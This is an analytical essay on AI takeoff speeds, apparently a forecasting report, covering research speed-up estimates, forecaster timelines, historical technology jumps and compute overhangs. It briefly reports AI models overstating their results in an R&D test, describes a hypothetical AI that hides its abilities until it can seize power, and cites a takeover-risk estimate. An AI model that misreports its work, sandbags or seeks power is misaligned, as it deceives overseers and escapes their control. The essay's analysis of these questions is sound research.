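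Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate one another's work and spend much of their time coordinating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speed-up serial labour acceleration, and says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing even a fourfold one.

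Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that its best internal model made them 12 times faster. But METR gave these polls little weight, and other measurements are much lower:

- In an experiment METR reported in February, AI made software developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.
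- In a survey by METR (2026) in May, participants typically reported working three times as fast, but said that the value of their work had risen by only 1.4 to 2 times.
- Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

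These figures make the agreement between the calculation and the polls less impressive, since people seem to report larger gains in speed than in useful output. They don't refute Cotra, because they cover different people and earlier models.

The calculation may imply an implausibly large speed-up. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency 1.7- to 2.5-fold. On these figures, chips have contributed more than software, so software would have to improve 3.5 to 5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Squaring this gives a speed-up of 12 to 25 times, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Either Anthropic's researchers have become extraordinarily productive, or one of the inputs is wrong. For example, AI may have caused less than 80% of the acceleration, or the index may not track effective compute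 very closely.

However, if METR is right about the cause, its finding weakens the argument that a shortage of compute for experiments will stop the loop at once. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, and compute was scarce, faster researchers could not have doubled progress unless Anthropic had also greatly increased its compute for experiments.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

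In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected somewhat slower progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

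One of their methods extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. They assume that the gain (the speed-up minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the speed-up needed for an automated coder is 20. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

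METR's report came out less than three months later. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the gain. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They admit that their model did not predict this. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4%.

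They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
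| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement among these six results is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them depend on METR's report or on data from Anthropic. An error in either source would shift several dates together. Davidson's model also assumes the point that sceptics dispute.

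The earliest date is also the least reliable, because it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model and therefore rest on unusual combinations of assumptions. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because matching both figures implies slower growth than matching the November figure alone. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

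The assumed shape of the growth curve can also move the projected date of full automation by a year. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that, as of August, its AI model Claude "leads" over 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a month, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-curve, the usual shape when a new technology replaces an old one, it reaches 90% in early 2027 and 99% by the middle of that year. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, or whether the last tenth of the work is much harder than the rest.

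### Can AI do the research itself?

A company can double its research pace by giving researchers better assistants. To replace the researchers, AI has to find good ideas on its own, and direct tests of this ability gave mixed results in 2026.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) tested whether AI could invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers chose AI models that had never seen the paper on this technique and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

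The test covers only one technique, and most researchers would probably also fail to match a particular successful paper on demand. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the technique, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could invent it. Tests like this go out of date quickly because each new model's training data may include the answer.

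In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had led the original projects rejected both results. Similarly, METR heard at Anthropic that AI helps greatly with carrying out research but does not yet do the most important parts alone.

The most striking result on the other side is about choosing experiments, which many people had expected to remain a human strength. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) used eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December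 2025.

This result bears on the worry that automated researchers would run short of compute, because an AI that learns as much from fewer experiments needs fewer chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks, so their test doesn't show that AI can decide which problem a laboratory should work on. That decision was a large part of what the AI in Owen and Bye's test got wrong or never reached.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI is starting to automate proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without those abilities, and he thinks this shows how little they may matter. In mathematics people want understanding as well as answers, whereas an AI company will accept any method that makes training more efficient, even if nobody knows why it works. Much of AI research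 could therefore consist of patiently recombining known ideas, which AI already does very well. Similarly, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

The analogy is good but limited, because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while a new training method may need a large and expensive run before anyone knows whether it works. AI systems can attempt thousands of mathematical problems in parallel, but no company can afford thousands of full-scale training runs.

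Researchers may soon struggle to settle these questions with tests. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

### What forecasters now expect

Several well-known forecasters restated their views in November. Most of the figures below assume that companies do not deliberately slow down.

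| Forecaster | AI that can take over AI research | AI better than people at nearly all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Christiano | No separate figure | About one in three within a year |
| Patel | Within a couple of years, possibly months | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
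| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No separate figure |
| Erdil | No separate figure | About 20% before 2029 |

Christiano gave his estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview. He also put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead at full speed. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

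Patel has changed his position the most. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He cites METR's findings, but says AI's progress in mathematics was a really important reason for the change.

Mowshowitz changed his view much less, because he already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, when it is only a serious possibility. He also thinks that a plan that works only if the decisive events happen in 2027 is as bad as one that assumes they won't happen that year.

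Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is the clearest sceptic of the group. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo trace most of their disagreement to the software intelligence explosion. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks one is more likely than not, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once it begins.

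METR's report can't settle that disagreement. It measured a period in which Anthropic kept adding chips, staff and data, while Erdil's doubt is about what would happen if only the software improved. A doubling of the pace is also compatible with a feedback loop that later fades.

These forecasts are a good reason to take a fast takeoff before 2030 seriously, since even Erdil's 20% is a high probability for an event of this size. But they are weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be, because the forecasters read the same reports and talk to one another, and several changed their minds within weeks of the same publication.

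### What happens to the 2035 path?

If going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks took four orders of magnitude more effective compute, the recent tenfold yearly growth would take AI from 20% in January 2027 to 100% by about 2031, even without acceleration. The table shows how METR's estimates would change that date. Its dates are based on the assumptions that a faster rise in the index means equally faster growth in effective compute, that the whole industry speeds up as much as Anthropic, and that the acceleration stays constant.

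| Acceleration | Growth in effective compute per year | Full cognitive automation, gap of 4 orders of magnitude | Gap of 6 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 13-fold | 2030 | 2032 |
| 1.4 times | 25-fold | 2029 | 2031 |
| 1.9 times | 79-fold | 2029 | 2030 |
| 2.9 times | 790-fold | 2028 | 2029 |

All of these dates are well before 2035. Even if acceleration stayed at 1.9, AI would go from 20% to 100% in about two years with the smaller gap, which is roughly the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff on Davidson's measure.

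A shortage of money, power or chips could still delay full cognitive automation into the 2030s. If the growth of both compute and algorithms fell to a third of its earlier pace, the date would be about 2039, or 2033 if AI then doubled that slower pace. The 2035 date remains possible, but it now requires a severe slowdown in compute growth, a gap wider than four orders of magnitude, or an acceleration that is temporary or confined to tests.

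The November forecasts seem to give the last possibility too little weight. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Patel also asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Faster progress on well-specified tasks may take a long time to produce AI that can do a whole job.

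The measurements provide much less evidence about physical work. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Even if AI could do all office work by 2029, full automation by 2035 would leave companies only six years to develop robots that can do every manual job and to build enough of them.

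## Is a sudden jump from a new paradigm likely?

Besides automated research, a new paradigm could speed up progress by lifting AI's abilities far above the earlier trend within weeks or months.

New methods have produced sudden gains in AI before, but the best-measured gains each equaled only about one or two years of ordinary progress at the time. If going from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute, a method that did it in one step would have to equal about four years of progress at the recent pace. Some other technologies have made much larger jumps than that.

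### Does a slightly worse version always come first?

Christiano argues that a jump is unlikely because a slightly worse version of a useful thing usually comes first and is itself useful. If a company can build AI that transforms the economy, somebody could probably have built a weaker system a year earlier, and many customers would have paid for it. People can also do the tasks that the weaker system can't. If science consists of 100 kinds of task and AI can do 5, people do the other 95. As AI goes from 5 to 15, research speeds up without an abrupt handover.

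Yudkowsky agrees that there are always precursors, but thinks they often achieve almost nothing. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of material that couldn't quite sustain one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed. On this view, AI with 19 of the 20 insights it needs might have far less than 95% of the effect of AI with all 20.

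Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued most about the step from chimpanzees to humans. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this step and the earlier one from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the step to humans led to mathematics and spacecraft. That step took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year, though the essay describes this comparison as very forced.

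Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability. Being slightly better at science would hardly have helped a chimpanzee survive, so easy improvements went unmade. AI companies look for such improvements. The essay compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and suddenly sells millions. Few companies that want to make money would wait that long to start selling.

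Yudkowsky answers that evolution selected our ancestors for chipping stone tools and outwitting one another, yet the brains it produced can also design nuclear power stations. He concludes that a fairly small change in design can bring a huge gain in generality, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

This is good evidence that such a change is possible, but weaker evidence that AI will get its general abilities in one step. So far AI has acquired them at different times. It already has some of the abilities that separate people from chimpanzees, such as language and mathematics, but it still can't do many ordinary office jobs reliably.

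### How often have other technologies jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and reaches 600. Five years later, a new invention has taken it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years.

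The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Many of these came from short or noisy trends, so they also judged whether each jump clearly departed from what came before. Fourteen of the hundred-year jumps did, and these were caused by ten events. The table shows seven of these events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
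| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
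| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, clear jump. This is more of an upper bound than an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8%.

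Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This fits Christiano's argument, since a feature can jump when somebody sacrifices everything else for it, while overall performance is harder to improve suddenly.

The same data cover several of the examples that Christiano and Yudkowsky rely on, and don't fully support either of them. Ships are one of Christiano's examples of gradual improvement, yet the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was also a commercial failure whose holds were never full. Chess supports Christiano better, because programs improved so steadily that a 2008 result only four years ahead of the trend stands out.

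Nuclear weapons support Yudkowsky's view, because nobody had a bomb even a tenth as powerful the year before. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much destruction a given sum of money could buy. The first aeroplane illustrates Christiano's point as much as Yudkowsky's. It was a breakthrough, but early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the first nonstop Atlantic flight came 16 years later.

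Yudkowsky's best example from AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. It used few new ideas but far surpassed earlier Go programs. Few companies had invested much in computer Go before, which may be why so much improvement was still possible. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on general AI, so they are less likely to overlook a comparably easy gain.

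The discovery of high-temperature superconductors is perhaps the closest parallel to a new AI paradigm. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found it near that limit in an unexpected class of ceramics, and a year later a related material superconducted above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.4 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

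Sharp changes in a trend's growth rate often coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a new paradigm would bring both a jump and faster progress afterwards.

### Did reasoning models and the transformer break the trend?

Reasoning models seem to have brought both a sudden jump in capabilities and faster progress afterwards. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models gained 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and 14 points a year afterwards. That December, OpenAI's o1 scored 143, while the best model without reasoning scored 135. That gap equals about 15 months of progress at the old rate.

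Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reaches a similar figure with a different method. It estimates that the gain was equivalent to using about ten times the training compute, or roughly a year's growth in effective compute, but stresses that this is highly uncertain. Reasoning models also cost much more to run.

The timing doesn't fit perfectly, however. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024, about half a year before the first reasoning model. Companies were changing several things at once, including how much reinforcement learning they used. Progress also didn't accelerate on one of the four measures Epoch AI examined in April, a programming test with only five attempts per task and no outside tools.

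A model can also leap ahead without a new paradigm. GPT-4 was mainly a much larger and better-trained version of an existing kind of model, yet it led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Christiano would expect leads to shrink like this as more companies compete.

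The transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, was a larger step. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. They trained small versions of both, and also removed newer components from a transformer to see how much each had helped.

Most individual components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this pattern gives the transformer a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels and a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels.

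A better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from made training another 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels. The gains the researchers could account for totaled 3,360-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer provided 72% of that total, and the transformer and the better balance together provided 88%. (Tadepalli's low estimate of efficiency progress uses an earlier version of this study, which put the total at nearly 7,000-fold.)

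These results partly support both sides. Just a few changes produced most of the measured progress, as Yudkowsky would expect, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest. But much of the transformer's benefit arrived gradually, as companies used more compute.

The study's largest models had 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what leading models have, so the big multiples are extrapolations. The study also stops in 2023 and didn't test improvements in data, which mattered more than network design in Patel's study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that many efficiency gains come from tuning for particular chips or model sizes. Tuning for each setup can only help so much, so these gains can't sustain an exponential trend indefinitely.

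Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how big a jump would have to be. A 77-fold gain is about two orders of magnitude, or two years of growth in effective compute at the recent pace. Reasoning models added about one order of magnitude. If a step of this size happens every several years, another within the next decade seems likely. Crossing the whole gap at once would take a 10,000-fold step, which is four orders of magnitude, about twice as many as the transformer added in 2017.

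AI Impacts' data can't show how unlikely a sudden jump is, because the study counted only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. AI is improving so quickly that a jump of four years' progress, too small for the study to count, could take it from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it.

A new method could also have a larger immediate effect than the transformer did. Its advantage might grow with compute, as the transformer's did, and companies now have far more compute than in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a method might look unimpressive in small experiments, or even do worse than existing methods. The first company to try it at full scale could then end up with a more capable model than it expected.

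### Why can scores leap while ability rises smoothly?

Some apparent jumps come from how people measure AI. If a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the reliability of each step raised to the power of the number of steps, so a small gain in reliability can turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

| Reliability of each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
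|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who tested AI only on 100-step tasks would see almost no successes until its reliability on each step passed 95%, and then a sudden breakthrough. Mistakes usually matter less on real tasks, because an AI can notice and correct them. But learning to correct mistakes can itself push a system over the threshold.

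ARC-AGI-3 is the most striking recent example. It is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players have to work out without instructions. The leading models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

Part of this leap comes from the scoring. The score for each level depends on the square of a player's efficiency compared with people (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so an AI that needs twice as many moves as a person gets only 25% of the credit (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). Suppose an AI completes every level but needs 16 times as many moves as a person, and its successors halve that number every two months. Over eight months of steady improvement, the scores would be 0.4%, 1.6%, 6%, 25% and 100%.

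The software around the model matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping that reasoning, and summarising older material when it became too long, tripled the score with no change to the model.

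Similarly, Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30%, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score for the same model with the company's own software.

But some of the improvement was real and fast. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. On a broader index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, the score rose 6 points between the two models, from 47 to 53. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a step change. Understanding a game's rules also seems to be a threshold, because ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they grasp its rules, to play about as efficiently as people.

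Thresholds can cause jumps in usefulness as well as in scores. A customer who needs a 100-step job done has little use for an AI that nearly always fails at it. The transatlantic speed records that AI Impacts examined jumped for the same reason. Planes flew faster and further every year, but they couldn't break the record until one could fly the whole way across. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The first intercontinental missile had to break the record by a wide margin, because an unpowered projectile can't travel that far unless it moves extremely fast.

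Grace notes that people who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump. Similarly, the reliability of each step predicts AI's future better than its success on long tasks does. The economy also contains jobs of many lengths. With 95% reliability per step, AI would complete most 10-step jobs but hardly any 100-step ones, so automation would spread from short jobs to long ones even if each job were automated suddenly.

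An AI that hides its abilities would be much harder to forecast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes one that wants to seize power but isn't yet strong enough. Its best strategy is to appear weaker than it is until it can succeed, so public measurements would understate its abilities until it seized power, when they would no longer matter.

### Do current methods lack something essential?

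Some researchers expect a jump because they think today's AI lacks an important part of human intelligence. People learn a job by doing it and remember what they learned. A language model can keep notes, but its weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed afterward. People also learn from far fewer examples. A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours and reads only a tiny fraction of the text used to train a leading model.

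Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for a strong version of this view in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He argued that language models will not scale to superintelligence and that the human brain is proof that a much more powerful learning method is possible. He expected that once someone found such a method, getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take little further research and fairly modest computing power. If Byrnes is right, measurements of today's models are of little use for predicting when the jump will come. LeCun also expects a different method, but this doesn't by itself imply a sudden takeoff.

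The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken the claim that current methods can't learn efficiently from little experience. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could finish the games. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. The model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used this to plan.

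However, this learning happens within a single short game with fixed rules and a definite goal. It doesn't show that AI can spend six months in an office and steadily improve at the job. ARC Prize says the games lack the complexity of the real world and the result isn't proof of AGI. Learning on the job is now the more convincing candidate for a missing ability, and its absence could help explain why leading models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

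One reply is that scaling will supply whatever is missing. Models trained to predict text learned to follow new instructions and solve unfamiliar puzzles without a new basic method for each ability. Longer memories and better notes might likewise amount to learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* similarly describes reasoning as continuous with earlier innovations. If so, continued scaling would produce something that looks like a new paradigm only in hindsight.

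Patel gives the other reply, that automated researchers will find the missing method. Yudkowsky has long argued that people underestimate how much faster research could become. If minds ran a million times as fast as ours, a year of thought would take 31 seconds, and we would have little reason to expect the next generation of chips to take the usual year and a half. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so progress should visibly speed up first.

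There is still little evidence that AI can invent such a method. Tadepalli's model measures how quickly AI takes over existing research tasks, not whether AI can invent a new paradigm. In Owen and Bye's experiment, AI fell far short of even a single recent human technique. Automated researchers would also face the problem that Gundlach and colleagues identified, since they might have to run very large experiments to recognise a method that works only at scale.

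Nobody has shown that current methods lack an essential ingredient, or that they can supply every ability full automation needs. A new paradigm is therefore much more likely to add to AI progress, as reasoning models did, than to complete full cognitive automation in a single step. A single-step jump becomes more plausible if current methods stall first while chips keep accumulating.

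## How could a stall and then a new paradigm compress the timeline?

Suppose AI progress stalls in 2028. Larger training runs cost more but barely improve the models, perhaps because developers have used up the useful text, or because the models still can't learn on the job. Existing AI remains useful, so companies keep buying chips to run it. Researchers keep looking for better methods, with more compute for experiments each year. When somebody finds one that works, the chips it needs are already in data centres. Progress that would otherwise require years of construction could then take about as long as training a few large models.

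A compute overhang is a stock of existing chips that current methods can't turn into much more capability. It can make the takeoff much shorter, but it doesn't necessarily make advanced AI arrive sooner, because the stall itself takes years.

### Where the idea of an overhang came from

Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He thought computing power had grown far beyond what anyone knew how to use for thinking, so getting AI right could cause a huge, sudden jump in capability.

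*Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a 2010 conference paper by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, links the speed of an AI takeoff to whether hardware or software is holding AI back. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes the argument. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI on roughly the biggest computer they can afford. They won't be able to run many more copies until they get more hardware, so the takeoff will go about as fast as hardware improves. If software is the limit, hardware will pass the necessary level years before anyone knows how to use it. Whoever finds the missing insight can then run a great many copies at once, or a much larger and faster version.

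Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be fairly gradual and a late one very sharp. Sandberg wrote that it seemed hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. They had a reason to expect software to get stuck, since machine intelligence had not made a comparable gain even though hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold. Some insights may have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for a year can't replace 1,000 people working for ten.

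The argument treats hardware and software as alternatives, which is a poor fit for recent AI. For more than a decade, companies have used extra compute to build better models without having to wait for one crucial insight. A stall would bring back the conditions that Shulman and Sandberg described.

Chess shows how large an overhang can be. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that modern chess algorithms need about 100 times less compute than older ones to play equally well, a gain equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. On that estimate, computers were fast enough to beat the world champion about ten years before IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, but nobody knew how to program them well enough.

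People use the term "overhang" for two different situations. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody writes the software. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes the likely result, in which AI systems copy themselves across the world's computers and soon outnumber people. This kind of overhang would exist on almost any path, because training a large model takes so much more compute than running one copy of it. The forum LessWrong's entry on *Computing Overhang* instead emphasises new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently. A stall adds this second kind of overhang, since the chips that pile up can be used to train a much more capable system as well as to run it.

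### A worked example: five flat years and a steep one

Suppose AI can readily do just under 20% of cognitive tasks at the end of 2028, and then stops improving for five years. Compute keeps doubling every year, somewhat slower than the 2.6-fold annual growth Epoch AI estimated in November 2026. By the end of 2033, companies have 32 times as much compute, but the extra compute barely improves AI built with the old methods.

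Researchers then find a method that is 300 times as efficient, which adds another 2.5 orders of magnitude, and it works at the scale of the new chips. Multiplying 32 by 300 gives 9,600, almost the four orders of magnitude that separated 20% from 100% in the earlier steady-growth example. This table compares the two paths, with effective compute on the steady path growing threefold a year from 2027.

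| Start of year | Cognitive tasks AI can do on the steady path | With a stall and then a new method |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | Under 20% |
| 2029 | 39% | Just under 20% |
| 2031 | 58% | Just under 20% |
| 2033 | 77% | Just under 20% |
| 2034 | 87% | Just under 20% |
| 2035 | 96% | About 100% |

The two paths reach full automation within months of each other, but people see eight years of growing automation on the steady path and about one year of it on the path with a stall and then a new paradigm.

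A year would be tight but not impossible. Edelman of Epoch AI considers three to six months a reasonable length for a large training run, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a company gains little by training for longer. At that length, a year would leave time for a few months of smaller experiments and then one or two runs at full scale.

A 300-fold gain in efficiency is large but has rough precedents. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, a 300-fold gain would ordinarily take between 1.4 and 5 years. It is also close to the transformer's extrapolated advantage over older networks at 2023 levels of compute. There may be plenty of room for improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)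 estimates, very roughly, that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. A 300-fold gain would close about half of that gap in orders of magnitude.

The longer the stall lasts, the smaller the breakthrough has to be. The next table assumes the same gap of four orders of magnitude and the same yearly doubling of compute.

| Length of stall | Growth in compute | Gain in efficiency needed to cover the rest |
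|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10,000 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 2,500 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | About 310 times |
| 8 years | 256 times | About 40 times |
| 10 years | 1,024 times | About 10 times |

After a ten-year stall, a new method about as valuable as reasoning models were in 2024 would be enough to compress the timeline, if it could also use the chips accumulated by then. This quantifies Shulman and Sandberg's claim that a late takeoff would be sharp.

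### What the stall compresses, and what it delays

The stall shortens the transition from partial to full automation, but it can also delay full automation. If AI had reached 20% automation at the end of 2028 and effective compute had then kept growing tenfold a year, full cognitive automation would have come four years later, at the end of 2032. With the stall, the transition takes one year, but full automation doesn't come until the end of 2034.

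The date could also be much later than 2034, because this arithmetic doesn't determine when somebody will have the necessary idea. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about Davidson's model, which leaves out new paradigms. A new paradigm wouldn't depend on reaching any particular level of compute, and a sufficiently clever person might come up with one today. If the idea came in 2045, full automation would come a decade later than on the steady path but could still arrive within a year of the discovery.

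Davidson measures a takeoff from the point where AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it can do all of them, so a small difference in where AI stalls can greatly change the result. Suppose AI stalls for five years, then a new paradigm takes it to full automation in one. The takeoff lasts one year if the stall is at 19% of tasks and six years if it is at 21%, even though the final leap is just as sudden. During the stall, society would have five years to get used to AI that does about a fifth of cognitive work, but it would get no experience with anything stronger.

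The timeline for automating physical work would be compressed much less. A new training method could give robots better control software in 2034, but companies would still have to build the robots. On the steady path, they start doing so in earnest around 2035, so full automation including manual work would probably still come around 2040 or later on both paths. A stall could delay it further if companies spent those years doubting that robots would ever be clever enough to be worth building.

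### Would companies keep buying chips during a stall?

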